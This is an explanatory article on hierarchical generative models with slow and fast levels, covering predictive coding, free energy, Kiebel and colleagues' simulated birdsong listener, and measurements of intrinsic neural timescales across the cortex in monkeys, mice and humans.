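# Hierarchical generative models with slow and fast levels as a model of the cortex and a design for artificial agents

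## What a generative model with slow and fast levels is

A hierarchical generative model is a probabilistic model that explains observations by hidden causes arranged in levels. Causes at higher levels shape those below them, and only the lowest level produces the observations themselves. In some of these models, the higher levels also change more slowly than the lower ones. Kiebel, Daunizeau and Friston (2008), in *A Hierarchy of Time-Scales and the Brain*, proposed that the cortex embodies such a model, with areas close to the senses tracking fast events and areas further away tracking the slow context in which those events unfold. Engineers have built robots, game-playing programs, video predictors and reasoning networks with a similar design.

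It is hard to judge how far brains and machines share this design. "Slow" has several meanings that are easy to confuse, and the statement that they do share it combines several claims, some of which could be true while others are false.

### Running a model forwards and backwards

*The Anatomy of Inference* (Parr and Friston, 2018) defines a generative model as a probabilistic description of how a given type of data might have come about. The model contains hidden states, which nobody observes directly, and has a prior, the probability of each hidden state before any data arrive, and a likelihood, the probability of the data given each hidden state. It can be run forwards to predict data, or backwards to get the posterior, the probability of each hidden state given the data. Running it backwards is called inference, or inverting the model.

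Parr and Friston illustrate the idea with reading. Letters make up words and words make up sentences, and each unit takes longer to read than the one before. The model generates text by starting with a sentence about some topic, picking words that suit it, and spelling them out. A reader sees only the marks on the page and has to work back from them to the letters, words, sentence, and topic.

Suppose a written word is "ca" followed by a smudge, and it is either "cat" or "car". In a sentence about pets, the prior might be 0.8 for "cat" and 0.2 for "car" (all numbers here are invented). Say a t would leave this smudge with probability 0.3 and an r with probability 0.6. Bayes' theorem multiplies each prior by its likelihood, which gives 0.24 for "cat" and 0.12 for "car", and then rescales the results to add up to one. The posterior for "cat" is two thirds, although the smudge looks more like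 an r. In a sentence about garages, with a prior of 0.1 for "cat", the posterior would be about 5%.

Evidence also travels upwards. The smudge has a total probability of 0.36 under the pets topic and 0.57 under the garage topic, so a reader who began with no idea of the topic should now put the chance of pets at 39%. Models of this kind infer slow causes from fast data in this way, here using one smudged letter to update the estimate of a topic that stays fixed for the whole sentence.

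### The same thing in symbols

Let y be the observation at each time step t, x the fast hidden state and z the slow one. A two-level model is then a product of three factors at every step:

p(y, x, z) = ∏ₜ p(yₜ | xₜ) · p(xₜ | xₜ₋₁, zₜ) · p(zₜ | zₜ₋₁)

The left factor is the likelihood. In the middle factor, the prior of the lower state x depends on the higher state z, just as the odds of "cat" depended on the topic. The last factor describes how z changes over time, and it makes z slow. If z keeps its value with probability 0.99 at each step, it holds each value for a hundred steps on average.

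A hierarchical model can have levels that don't differ in speed. *The Bayesian Reflex* (2026) gives the general form of such a model as a chain in which each level depends on the one above, without reference to time. A photograph can have hidden causes at several levels (a scene, its objects, their edges), with no level slower than another.

The higher state can influence the lower one in different ways. Parr and Friston describe models in which it sets the starting state of a short lower-level sequence, much as a sentence determines its first word. In *Dynamic predictive coding* (Jiang and Rao, 2024), it sets the rule by which the lower state changes. The lower level has five learned transition matrices, each of which maps the state for one video frame to the state for the next, and the higher state sets the weights for mixing them. While an image keeps drifting left, the same weights keep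 predicting well, so the higher state can stay constant. When the motion changes, the predictions fail, and the error moves the higher state to a new value.

### Prediction error and free energy

That failure has a formula. Bogacz (2017), in *A tutorial on the free-energy framework for modelling perception and learning*, works through the smallest possible case: an animal estimates the size φ of a piece of food from the light u that it reflects, where a piece of size φ reflects g(φ) = φ² on average. The prediction error is

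ε = (u − g(φ)) / Σ

where Σ is the variance of the light signal, so that an unreliable signal counts for less. Bogacz sets the prior mean for size at 3, the observed light at 2 and both variances at 1. An estimate that starts at 3 predicts a brightness of 9 and is out by 7, so it falls fast. A matching error, between the estimate and the prior mean, pulls it back up. The two pulls cancel at about 1.6, between the 1.4 that the light alone would suggest and the 3 of the prior.

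In a hierarchy, the prior mean at one level is the prediction from the level above, and the same subtraction repeats all the way up. Predictive coding is the proposal that the cortex works like this. *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* (Rao, Sathish and colleagues, 2025) describes the version that Rao and Dana Ballard put forward in the 1990s, in which connections from higher to lower areas carry predictions and connections from lower to higher areas carry the errors. The errors quickly correct the current estimates and gradually change the connection strengths, which is learning.

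Variational free energy puts a single number on how well all this is going. Ideally one would score a model by its surprise, −ln p(y), which is large when the model gave the data a low probability. But p(y) is a sum over every possible hidden cause, and that sum is usually out of reach. Free energy replaces it with a quantity that anyone holding a provisional guess q(x) about the causes can compute:

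F = ⟨ln q(x) − ln p(y, x)⟩ = −ln p(y) + D[q(x) ‖ p(x | y)]

The angle brackets mean an average under q. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the guess is from the true posterior and is never negative. So F is never below the surprise, and equals it when the guess is exactly right. In the pets sentence, the surprise of the smudge is −ln 0.36, or 1.02. Someone certain of "car" has a free energy of 2.12. Keeping the prior odds of 0.8 to 0.2 gives 1.07, and using the correct two thirds gives 1.02.

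Inference lowers F by improving the guess, and learning lowers it by improving the model. Active inference, the framework that Karl Friston and colleagues built on this quantity, adds action, which can lower F by changing the data. The minimisation can also be split between layers, as in *Online Generalised Predictive Coding* (2026), where each pair of neighbouring layers minimises its own free energy and these local steps together invert the whole hierarchy.

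### What makes one cortical area higher than another

The cortex has up to six layers of cells, and connections between areas start and end in particular layers. Forward connections, which lead away from the senses, start mainly in the superficial (upper) layers and end in layer 4 of the next area. Backward connections start mainly in the deep layers and end outside layer 4. Anatomists use this pattern to order the areas into the cortical hierarchy.

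The rule is a matter of degree. In *Anatomy of hierarchy*, Markov, Vezoli and colleagues (2013) injected the cortex of macaque monkeys with dyes that travel back along nerve fibres to the cells the fibres come from, then measured the percentage of those cells in the upper layers. This score is 100% for a purely forward pathway and 0% for a purely backward one, and many pathways fall between. The projection from the primary visual cortex to area MT, which handles motion, scores 89%. Markov and colleagues treat the score as a measure of hierarchical distance. They wanted such a measure because an earlier analysis of the classic diagram of the visual hierarchy found 150,000 orderings that fitted the wiring data equally well. Anyone who says that higher areas are slower therefore has to specify the ordering.

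A brain would need two-way wiring to invert a hierarchical model, with predictions going down and errors coming up, but the wiring does not show that the brain does this. Markov and colleagues note that many researchers think of backward connections as adjusting the responses of lower areas, and an adjustment need not be a prediction. The theory also needed an extra assumption to fit the anatomy. Parr and Friston first place the cells that encode estimates in the superficial layers. Because backward connections start in the deep layers, they then assume a second copy of those cells there, which they call the most obvious solution, though perhaps not the only one.

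### Four meanings of "slow"

Some causes in the world change slowly. In *Neuronal Sequence Models for Bayesian Online Inference*, Frölich, Marković and Kiebel (2021) give the example of a person who keeps walking for minutes while their limbs swing back and forth every second. This difference in speed exists in the surroundings, whether or not a brain is observing them.

A unit, meaning a model neuron, can have a large time constant τ. The usual leaky unit follows

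xₜ₊₁ = (1 − 1/τ) · xₜ + (1/τ) · input

In *Emergence of Functional Hierarchy in a Multiple Timescale Neural Network Model*, Yamashita and Tani (2008) controlled a robot with a network whose fast units had τ = 5 and whose slow units had τ = 70. With no input, a fast unit keeps four fifths of its activity at each step, so its activity halves in about three steps. A slow unit keeps 69/70 of its activity at each step and takes about 48 steps to halve. The slow unit also takes in only a seventieth of any new input per step, compared with a fifth for the fast unit, so it responds more slowly.

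A level can update less often than the level below it. This is different from having a large time constant, though both are often called "slow". A leaky unit with a large time constant changes a little at every step, while a level that updates every tenth step holds its value exactly for nine steps and may then replace it completely.

Finally, measured activity can persist. Neuroscientists record a neuron or an area, compute how strongly its activity correlates with its own past, and fit a decay curve, whose time constant is called the intrinsic timescale. Zeraati, Levina and colleagues (2024), in *Neural timescales from a computational perspective*, warn that this timescale generally differs from the units' own τ. Their linear network shows why. If units with τ = 5 feed nine tenths of their activity back to themselves, the feedback nearly cancels the leak and the activity decays with a time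 constant of 50, so an experimenter would measure a long timescale in an area whose cells are all fast.

A brain region can also represent slow things without having slow neurons. Frölich and colleagues cite recordings from the olfactory system in which neurons responded to an unchanging odour with an elaborate sequence of activity, and the particular sequence identified the odour. Time cells do something similar for memory. Each fires at its own moment after an event, and their sequence records how long ago the event was.

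Sarkar and Howard (2026), in *Hierarchical temporal receptive windows and zero-shot timescale generalization*, tested the point in an artificial network built on time cells. They gave every layer the same time constants and trained the network to classify sequences of 81 symbols, in which three "letters" made a "word", three words a "sentence", and so on. Then they scrambled the input in chunks of different sizes to find each layer's temporal receptive window, the length of past input that affects its present response. The window grew from about one symbol in the first layer to roughly a whole sequence in the fourth. Every layer had some slow units, but the top layer had no more than the bottom, so the growth came from stacking the layers.

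Jiang and Rao did not give the higher level of their model a longer time constant, but after training on video its activity persisted for 5.49 steps, compared with 2.18 for the lower level. Kiebel and colleagues had likewise attributed the separation of timescales in their own proposal to the model of the environment, not to an inherent property of coupled neurons.

### Four claims inside the analogy

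The claim about the world is that causes are nested in time, with slow ones governing fast ones. Kiebel and colleagues explicitly assume that the world can be modeled as a hierarchy of dynamical systems in which the output of one controls the motion of the next. The claim would gain support if a model with slow variables predicted data better than an equally large model without them. It would lose support if no compact slow variable captured the data's long-range structure, or if the slow variables changed without affecting anything fast. The claim could well hold for speech and fail for, say, a crowded street.

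The gradient claim is that higher cortical areas are slower. Testing it requires ranking areas by anatomy, because an ordering chosen to fit the timescales would prove nothing. Zeraati and colleagues report that timescales rise with anatomical rank across recording methods and species. They also report that even the highest areas contain many fast neurons, and that a neuron's timescale at rest does not correlate with its timescale while responding to a stimulus. A real gradient in the averages can therefore reveal little about what any given neuron is doing. It is also only indirectly relevant to the 2008 proposal, which concerned how quickly the things an area represents change.

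The generative claim, that higher areas predict lower ones, is separate from the claim that higher areas are slower, and it is the one most often taken for granted once a gradient of timescales has been found. Sarkar and Howard's first network has a clean hierarchy of timescales, yet it is purely feedforward and sorts sequences into classes without ever predicting its input. Evidence for prediction has to include signals going down the hierarchy that carry the specific content of an input before it arrives, and signals going up that shrink when the input matches the prediction. The generative claim would lose its support, however slow the higher areas were, if backward signals only turned the lower area's responses up or down, or if the smaller response to an expected stimulus came from neuronal fatigue.

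The design claim is that artificial agents with slow and fast levels perform better because the levels run at different speeds. This can be tested with an ablation, an experiment that removes or equalises one part of a system to see what that part contributed. Here the ablation would give both levels the same speed and keep everything else the same. A high score alone cannot establish the claim, since a new system usually differs from its rivals in size, training and much else. If performance drops in the ablation, and drops most on tasks with long-range structure, that supports the claim. If performance stays the same, something else in the system is responsible for it, and the resemblance to the cortex does not explain why the system works.

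## A simulated bird that recognises song at two speeds

The 2008 proposal rests partly on a simulation in which one bird listens to another. Kiebel and colleagues chose birdsong because earlier modellers had described a singing bird as a hierarchical, nonlinear system, with a slow pattern generator driving a fast vocal organ. A song may also carry information at several speeds. The pitch and loudness of a chirp could reflect the singer's size and strength, and the length of the whole song could reflect the singer's fitness. Kiebel and colleagues suspected that human speech works similarly, but noted that there was much less experimental evidence for this.

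### How the slow system controls the fast one

The singer has two levels, and each is a Lorenz system. This is a set of three equations that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz developed in 1963 as a simplified model of air heated from below. With a parameter T added to set the pace, the equations are:

T · dx₁/dt = a(x₂ − x₁)

T · dx₂/dt = x₁(ν − x₃) − x₂

T · dx₃/dt = x₁x₂ − c·x₃

Kiebel and colleagues set a to 10 and c to 8/3 at both levels. The behaviour then depends on ν, called the Rayleigh number. When ν is below about 24, the three states generally spiral into a resting point. Above that, they never settle and loop irregularly through the butterfly-shaped Lorenz attractor.

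The slow level has T = 2 seconds and a fixed ν of 32, so its states keep changing. The fast level has T = 0.25 seconds, and its ν is the output of the slow level. The fast level runs eight times faster, which Kiebel and colleagues round up to an order of magnitude. Two of the fast level's states make the song. The size of x₂ sets the loudness, and x₃ sets the pitch, between two and five kilohertz.

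While the slow output is high, the fast level swings back and forth and produces a run of chirps. When the slow output falls, the swings die down. Friston and Kiebel (2009), in *Cortical circuits for perceptual inference*, built a nearly identical singer and described its slow level as switching the fast one on and off. In that version, lowering ν also gave fewer chirps at a lower pitch. The pitch drops because the fast level's non-zero resting points lie at x₃ = ν − 1, so a lower ν lowers x₃.

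A single value of the slow state therefore stands for a whole sequence of chirps. Friston and Kiebel tested this by holding the slow level at three different settings, which produced three songs. The listener had no prior expectation about the settings and identified the right one for each song after about 600 milliseconds. In the song they show in detail, this was after the second chirp.

This only works because the coupling is nonlinear. If the equations were linear, each level would filter the input from above, strengthening or weakening its frequencies without creating new ones, so a slow wave that rises and falls once every two seconds would come out as another slow wave. A linear fast level could have its own rhythm, but the slow input would only add to that rhythm and could never start it, stop it or change its speed. In the Lorenz equations, ν multiplies x₁, so the slow state changes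 the rule by which the fast states move.

Jiang and Rao describe their model as a generalisation of the bird model. The bird's slow level sets one parameter of the fast level's dynamics, whereas the higher level of their video model determines the whole transition rule.

### How the listener recovers both levels

The listening bird has the same equations as the singer but receives only the sonogram, a record of loudness and pitch over time. From this it has to infer three fast states, three slow states and the value of ν that links them. Two of the fast states are easy to infer because they are the loudness and pitch themselves. The third fast state and everything at the slow level are hidden.

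The listener holds an estimate of each quantity and revises all of them as the sound arrives. Its fast estimates predict the sonogram, and the prediction error corrects them. Its slow estimates predict ν. The error there is

ε = ν̂ − g(x̂)

where ν̂ is the listener's current estimate of ν, x̂ stands for its estimates of the slow states, and g(x̂) is the value of ν that they predict.

Suppose the slow level predicts a ν of 20, at which the chirps should be dying away, but they continue at full strength. The errors in the sonogram push the estimate ν̂ up to 26 (both numbers are invented). The gap of 6 passes to the slow level and moves its estimates until they predict a higher ν. The gap also restrains ν̂, so one odd chirp can't move it very far.

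Friston and Kiebel describe the wiring this would need in a brain. Each level has one population of cells for estimates and another for errors, and sends only the errors up to the next level. To match the anatomy of forward and backward connections, they place the error cells in the superficial layers and the estimate cells in the deep ones, an assignment they call speculative.

For every hidden state, the listening bird also estimates the velocity, the acceleration and so on, up to the sixth derivative, which lets it extrapolate a short way ahead. The slow level predicts the kind of chirp sequence, and the fast level uses these estimates to predict the next moment within it.

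When Kiebel and colleagues' simulated listener heard an intact two-second song, it estimated the fast states with high confidence throughout. It also tracked the slow states correctly, though sometimes with very large uncertainty. It received information about the three slow states only through the single number ν.

### Silence, a missing level and a noisy song

Kiebel and colleagues then stopped the song after 1.4 seconds, which removed the last two chirps. The listener's fast level took about 100 milliseconds to settle on silence. Its slow level continued along the expected course, but its uncertainty rose sharply, and both levels briefly had large prediction errors. Kiebel and colleagues used these errors to simulate electrical recordings, on the assumption that such recordings reflect prediction error. The simulated recordings showed a burst of activity in response to the missing chirps.

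They next removed the slow level and repeated the test. The one-level listener settled on silence in about 10 milliseconds, and its response to the missing chirps was smaller and shorter. It followed the intact song well, but with more prediction error than the full listener.

By the usual standard, the two-level listener was the worse model of an interrupted song. Kiebel and colleagues accept this but argue that the larger error is useful to the animal because it marks when something important may have happened, such as the arrival of a cat. They add that only the two-level listener can infer slow causes, which might include how strong and well fed the singer is.

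However, a delayed response to silence is weak evidence of prediction, because a unit that simply reacts slowly would also keep responding after the sound stopped, and the mismatch would look like an error. In the 2009 simulation, Friston and Kiebel cut the song after the fifth chirp, and the listener briefly perceived a chirp that was not there, at the moment the next one was due and at slightly too low a pitch. Slow reactions can't explain a response timed to an expected event. Experimenters look for the same kind of signal in real brains, and *Auditory cortex neurons that encode negative prediction errors respond to omissions* describes cells that respond when an expected sound fails to arrive.

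For the third test, Kiebel and colleagues made the sensory noise ten times stronger. The two-level listener still followed the song but missed the third syllable. The one-level listener failed to predict the song at all. When the input was poor, the slow level's predictions kept the fast level tracking the song.

It is less clear how much of the listener's ability comes from the slow level. Friston and Kiebel damaged their simulated bird in two ways. In one version they cut the connections that carry expectations down from the slow level. In the other they cut only the connections that let each level extrapolate its own motion. Neither bird recognised the song properly, but losing the slow level's guidance did less harm. The bird that could not extrapolate still followed the pitch but lost the tempo and could not divide the sound into chirps. So most of the moment-to-moment skill came from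 processing within each level, and the slow level mattered more when the sound was unreliable.

### From the bird to the cortex

Kiebel and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that the cortex is organised like their listener. One comes from backward connections. Forward connections tend to drive the areas they reach, while backward connections tend to modulate them, changing how they respond to other input. Backward connections also typically have slower synapses, and they reach upper layers rich in NMDA receptors, whose effect depends on the cell's voltage. In these respects, backward connections resemble the slow level of the simulated bird, which changes the fast level's rule of motion.

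The resemblance is real, but it doesn't show which account of the cortex is right, because slow, modulatory effects would also be expected if backward connections only adjusted the responses of lower areas.

The other kind of evidence is a gradient across the cortex. Kiebel and colleagues reason that long connections are costly, so levels that communicate a lot should lie next to each other. Fast levels should then be close to the primary sensory areas and slow ones far away, with intermediate speeds in between. From a review of the literature, they estimated the timescale of the events in the world that each region represents:

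| Region | Proposed role | Timescale of what it represents |
|---|---|---|
| Sensory and association cortex | Processing sensory input | Milliseconds to hundreds of milliseconds |
| Primary motor and premotor cortex | Predicting the sensory effects of movements | Tens of milliseconds to seconds |
| Rostral anterior cingulate cortex | Supplying context for predicting actions | Tens of seconds to much longer |
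| Lateral prefrontal cortex | Cognitive control | Tens of seconds to much longer |
| Orbitofrontal cortex | Representing the most stable states of the environment | Very long periods |

Timescales get slower from the back of the brain towards the front. Kiebel and colleagues call the figures rough estimates, and the ranges are too coarse to rank every area. Those for sensory and motor areas overlap, and the anterior cingulate and lateral prefrontal cortex have the same range. The areas are ordered by their position along the brain, not by their anatomical ranking.

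### One hierarchy or two

The table treats the whole cortex as a single hierarchy, with the motor areas in the middle. The neuroscientist Joaquín Fuster had long argued for two hierarchies. *Cognitive Networks (Cognits) Process and Maintain Working Memory* (Fuster, 2022), a later statement of his view, describes a perceptual hierarchy at the back of the cortex and an executive one at the front. The perceptual hierarchy starts from the primary sensory areas and holds memories that come through the senses, while the executive hierarchy starts from the primary motor cortex and holds memories of actions. Both become more abstract at higher levels, and connections between them form a loop in which each action changes the world and so leads to the next perception.

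Kiebel and colleagues replied to earlier versions of this view from their own theory. If the brain's only task is to predict its sensory input, then motor areas are also predicting, since a command to move the arm is a prediction of what the movement will feel like. In that case, the division between perception and action "might prove unnecessary". This argument for merging the two hierarchies depends on accepting the free-energy principle, the theory that brains act so as to minimise surprise.

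Fuster bases the division on the effects of brain damage. Lesions at the back of the human cortex mainly impair perceptual memory, such as the ability to recognise objects, while lesions at the front mainly impair planning and other executive functions. But this doesn't rule out a single hierarchy, since damage to different levels of one hierarchy should also have different effects. Fuster also describes the perceptual hierarchy as culminating in the prefrontal cortex, which makes his view closer to the single-hierarchy view at the top level.

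More recent work on the frontal lobe supports part of the proposed gradient. Nee and D'Esposito (2016), in *The hierarchical organization of the lateral prefrontal cortex*, scanned 24 people while they judged whether each letter followed the previous one in the word "tablet", or whether each location came next in tracing a star. In some blocks they also had to remember their place in the sequence during a series of distractors. Holding this information over time activated the areas furthest forward. Switching rules mainly activated the middle areas, and attending to the right feature of the stimulus activated those at the back.

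Nee and D'Esposito then fitted a model of how strongly the areas influenced one another. The middle areas had the strongest outgoing influence relative to what they received, which put them at the top of the hierarchy instead of the most forward areas. In the simulated bird, the slowest level is also in control, but in the frontal lobe, the areas that bridge the longest gaps in time may not have the most influence over the rest.

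Chau, Law and colleagues (2025), in *Complex functions of human lateral frontopolar cortex*, cite a lesion study in which patients with damage to the premotor cortex, toward the back of the frontal lobe, did badly on tasks ranging from concrete to abstract, while patients with damage further forward did badly only on the abstract ones. This fits the simulated listener, which could still follow a clean song without its slow level. But Chau and colleagues also note that several hierarchies may coexist, and that the order of areas in the macaque brain depends on whether the animal is processing sights or touches. If so, a single ordering of the whole cortex by timescale would be at best an average of several different orderings.

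### What the simulation takes for granted

The simulated listener does not have to discover how the song works. It has the singer's own equations, and Friston and Kiebel state that they assume the parameters "have already been learnt". Kiebel and colleagues also built a slow cause into the song, so it is hardly surprising that the full listener did better with noisy input than a listener with half the equations.

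The slowness also comes from values that Kiebel and colleagues chose, T = 2 seconds at one level and 0.25 seconds at the other. They write correctly that they did not tune the inference procedure to make the higher level slow, but the slow guidance follows from the model that the listener inverts, where they set T. The lesion test can't show that the difference in speed matters, because it removes the upper level entirely. The informative comparison would be with an upper level that runs at the same speed as the lower one.

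Kiebel and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of principle, and call the bird a metaphor for how the human brain might exploit temporal structure. It succeeds as a proof of principle because it shows that a listener can recover a slow, chaotic cause from fast sound through a nonlinear coupling, which one could reasonably have doubted before.

They also argue by induction that a listener could invert a hierarchy of any depth, because both levels use the same equations. The equations allow a third level, but the simulation does not show how accurately a listener could infer it. A third level would have to be inferred from the second, and the listener's estimates of the second level were already very uncertain at times.

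Several later models still set the speeds by hand. *Recognizing Sequences of Sequences* replaces the Lorenz systems with networks that visit a set of states in a fixed order, and again makes each level slower than the one below. *A Duet for one* returns to the pair of Lorenz systems, with the slow one working over seconds and the fast one over about 100 milliseconds. *A Hierarchical Neuronal Model for Generation and Online Recognition of Birdsongs* (Yildiz and Kiebel, 2011) makes the singer more realistic by modelling two songbird brain nuclei, HVC and RA, along with the vocal organ and breathing. *From Birdsong to Human Speech Recognition* (Yildiz, von Kriegstein and Kiebel, 2013) applies the approach to learning and recognising human speech.

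Learning can produce slow levels without such settings. Kiebel and colleagues mention a network by the neuroscientist Matthew Botvinick in which a hierarchy of timescales emerged from training. The higher level that Jiang and Rao trained on video also became slower without a longer time constant. It stayed slower when they replaced the video with random noise, and its activity persisted for 3.11 steps, compared with 0.18 for the lower level. The difference therefore did not depend only on the video playing at the time.

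Jiang and Rao also built a three-level version, which is relevant to the argument by induction. They trained it on videos of handwritten digits that bounced off the edges of the frame, some straight back and some turning clockwise. The signals sent down by the third level identified the type of bounce with 92.7% accuracy, compared with 66.4% for those from the second level. The second level's signals were better at identifying the direction of motion, which changes more often, with 74.5% accuracy against 38.0%. However, Jiang and Rao helped the network by pretraining the transition rules of the lower levels and by allowing the second level to move to a new state only when the error below it passed a set threshold.

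Kiebel and colleagues suggest testing their 2008 proposal by changing the timescale of the sensory input and observing which areas respond. They state that their paper is about represented causes, not hierarchies of neuronal dynamics, and that neuronal activity may reflect the inference procedure more than the timing of the input.

The distinction between slow causes in the world and slow activity in neurons is hard to maintain in the simulation, because the activity of the model neurons is the estimate of those causes. If the estimate of a slow cause changes slowly, so does the activity of the cells that encode it, though the error cells beside them can still respond quickly. A year later, Friston and Kiebel likewise suggested that neuronal representations should change more slowly at higher levels. The slow synapses of backward connections, which the 2008 paper offers as support, are also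 a property of neurons and not of the world. Whether slow activity in the front of the brain supports the proposal therefore depends on how neurons encode estimates, which the simulation assumes.

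## How long neural activity persists in different cortical areas

When Kiebel and colleagues made their proposal in 2008, there was little direct evidence that cortical areas differ in how long their activity lasts. In *A hierarchy of intrinsic timescales across primate cortex*, John Murray and colleagues (2014) looked for such evidence in single-neuron recordings that six research groups had made from 26 macaque monkeys. The recordings covered seven areas: the motion area MT; the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), an association area in the parietal lobe; the primary and secondary somatosensory areas (S1 and S2), which handle touch; and the lateral prefrontal, orbitofrontal and anterior cingulate cortex at the front of the brain.

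Murray and colleagues used only data from the foreperiod, the half second or more at the start of each trial when the monkey waits while staring at a dot or holding a lever. Almost nothing in the task changes during this time, so a difference between areas is unlikely to come from the stimulus.

### From spike counts to a time constant

Even while a monkey waits, a neuron fires more on some trials than on others. The intrinsic timescale measures how long these differences last.

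Murray and colleagues divided the foreperiod into bins of 50 milliseconds and counted each neuron's spikes in every bin on every trial. They then took two bins, say the first and the third, and computed the correlation between their counts across trials. The correlation is positive if trials with extra spikes in the first bin also tend to have extra spikes in the third. It uses only deviations from each bin's own average, so a build-up in firing that happens on every trial has no effect. Doing this for every pair of bins gives the autocorrelation, which usually falls as the lag between the bins grows. They fitted the fall with an exponential curve:

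R(kΔ) = A · [exp(−kΔ/τ) + B]

Here Δ is the width of a bin, k is the number of bins between the two counts, A sets the overall size of the correlation, and τ is the intrinsic timescale. The curve falls toward A·B but never goes below it.

Suppose the floor is 0.05 and the correlations at lags of 50, 100 and 150 milliseconds are 0.193, 0.153 and 0.124 (invented numbers). Subtracting the floor leaves 0.143, 0.103 and 0.074, each about 0.72 times the one before. The timescale is then −50 / ln 0.72, or about 150 milliseconds.

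A fluctuation that lasts ten seconds looks flat in the half-second foreperiod, so it raises the floor B and is not captured by τ. The method therefore measures how quickly the fast fluctuations in an area die away, but not how long its slowest ones last. Murray and colleagues also fitted one curve to all the neurons of an area together, so each τ describes a population. They left out the shortest lags in areas where neurons that had just fired were briefly less likely to fire again.

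### Seven areas in the monkey

Within each data set the timescales differed between areas, over a range of roughly 50 to 350 milliseconds:

| Area | Data sets | Intrinsic timescale (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| MT (visual motion) | 2 | 64–77 |
| S1 (touch) | 1 | 65 |
| LIP (parietal association) | 2 | 91–138 |
| S2 (touch) | 1 | 149 |
| Lateral prefrontal | 5 | 127–195 |
| Orbitofrontal | 2 | 176–188 |
| Anterior cingulate | 3 | 257–340 |

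The order of the areas by timescale matched the anatomical hierarchy, with a rank correlation of 0.97. The correlation was calculated from only five areas at a time, the three frontal areas plus either the two visual or the two touch areas. The timescales also vary between laboratories. The lateral prefrontal cortex had a timescale of 127 milliseconds in one data set, shorter than that of LIP in another. Comparisons within a laboratory are safer, and in those the frontal areas were always slower than the sensory ones.

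In one of the data sets, these timescales may be linked to behaviour. The monkeys were playing matching pennies, a competitive game in which the outcomes of earlier rounds affect later choices. Earlier work had measured how long a reward influenced each neuron's firing. This influence lasted about ten times longer than the intrinsic timescale, but the areas ranked in the same order, with LIP fastest and the anterior cingulate slowest. Murray and colleagues suggest that a short timescale lets sensory areas follow a changing stimulus, while a long one lets prefrontal areas average out noise.

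### The mouse visual system

The mouse is a harder test because its visual hierarchy is shallower than the monkey's, its areas are more alike, and the primary visual cortex (V1) sends connections directly to nearly all the others. *Signatures of hierarchical temporal processing in the mouse visual system* (Rudelt, González Marx and colleagues, 2024) analysed neurons in six visual cortical areas of mice watching a natural movie.

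They computed a decay constant much as Murray and colleagues did, but for each neuron separately and from continuous activity instead of across trials. They also measured predictability, the proportion of the information in a neuron's present spiking that its own past spiking provides. This proportion grows as more of the past is included, then levels off. The information timescale is the typical time over which it grows. Predictability here means how well an observer could forecast a neuron's spiking from its own history, not whether the neuron itself predicts anything.

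The median decay constant rose with an area's anatomical hierarchy score (r = 0.91), as did the median information timescale (r = 0.87), while predictability fell (r = −0.92). Because V1 might have produced these correlations on its own, Rudelt and colleagues compared two statistical models. One gave V1 one typical value and all the higher areas another, while the other let the value change steadily with the hierarchy score. On data left out of the fit, the second model predicted both timescales better, but the two models did about equally well for predictability.

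The rostrolateral area was nearly as fast as V1, although it had a higher score than the slower lateromedial area. This exception may depend on how the areas are ranked. *Deciphering neuronal variability across states reveals dynamic sensory encoding*, which uses recordings from the same programme, ranks the rostrolateral area directly above V1 and below the lateromedial area, an order that fits its speed.

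Siegle and colleagues (2021), who first analysed these recordings, had found no gradient of intrinsic timescales in spontaneous activity. Rudelt and colleagues think the most likely reason is the maximum lag used in the fit. When they limited the fit to lags under one second, the timescales were much shorter and no longer correlated with the hierarchy. Above one second, the exact limit made no difference. The information timescale, which involves no exponential fit, showed a similar gradient, which makes the positive result more convincing.

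Rudelt and colleagues then compared neural activity during the movie with activity during a plain grey screen. The median decay constant differed by 0.3%, and its gradient along the hierarchy remained without the movie, so the movie was not the main source of the gradient. The median predictability differed by about 22%, and its decline along the hierarchy was no longer credible without the movie.

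### Other species and the rest of the brain

In humans, the evidence comes mostly from signals that combine many cells. *Neuronal timescales are functionally dynamic and shaped by cortical microarchitecture* uses a minute of resting activity from each of 106 patients who had electrodes in or on the brain. Timescales increased from sensory and motor areas towards association areas. They were about ten times shorter than those computed from spikes, because the electrical signal mainly reflects the faster currents at synapses and membranes. Studies using different methods can therefore be compared on how they order the areas, but not on the absolute length of the timescales. *A hierarchy of time constants and reliable signal propagation* reports a similar ordering in anaesthetised marmosets, which are small monkeys. If the gradient persists under anaesthesia, it can hardly depend on what an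 alert animal is expecting.

In *Consistent hierarchies of single-neuron timescales in mice, macaques and humans*, Zeisler, Love and colleagues (2024) applied the same method to 17,458 single neurons from all three species. In each species, activity persisted longest in the anterior cingulate cortex and most briefly in the hippocampus. Compared with mice and macaques, humans had briefer activity in the amygdala and longer-lasting activity in the orbitofrontal cortex. The hippocampus fits poorly with a simple rule that activity slows with distance from the senses, since the classic diagram of the visual hierarchy puts it at the top.

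The widest survey so far is *Brain-wide organization of intrinsic timescales at single-neuron resolution* (Shi, Zeraati and colleagues, 2025). It uses recordings from 223 regions of the mouse brain, made during ten minutes without a task or stimulus by the International Brain Laboratory, a consortium that runs the same experiment in many laboratories. The survey obtained good timescale fits for 11,468 neurons. Across 36 cortical areas, the median timescale correlated with the anatomical hierarchy at r = 0.41. The hierarchy therefore accounts for only about a sixth of the variation between areas, far less than the near-perfect correlations from five or six areas suggested. The correlation was not significant in the thalamus, which relays signals to the cortex.

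The slowest neurons were outside the cortex, in the midbrain and hindbrain, where median timescales were about five times longer than in the forebrain and reached several seconds in many areas. Shi and colleagues point out that these evolutionarily old structures regulate breathing, circulation and gait, which unfold over seconds to hours. So a region can be slow without holding an abstract summary of the world or being far from the senses or muscles.

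In the survey, a neuron's region accounted for only 2.5% of the variance in timescales, so an area's median is a poor guide to the timescales of its individual neurons. The pattern of gene expression in the surrounding cube of tissue, 0.2 millimetres on a side, accounted for 14%.

### Slowness from stronger local excitation

As in the linear network of Zeraati and colleagues, a population that excites itself can be slow even if its cells are fast. Its effective time constant is τ / (1 − w), where τ is the time constant of a single cell and w is the fraction of activity fed back. Raising w from 0.8 to 0.95 therefore makes the population four times slower.

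*A Large-Scale Circuit Mechanism for Hierarchical Dynamical Processing in the Primate Cortex* (Chaudhuri, Knoblauch and colleagues, 2015) builds this effect into a model of 29 macaque areas. Each area has one excitatory and one inhibitory population, and the strengths of the 536 connections between areas come from tracing experiments. The areas differ locally only in the strength of excitation, which increases with anatomical rank. Chaudhuri and colleagues based this increase on counts of dendritic spines, the small protrusions on which neurons receive most of their excitatory input. Neurons in prefrontal areas have many more spines than those in primary sensory areas.

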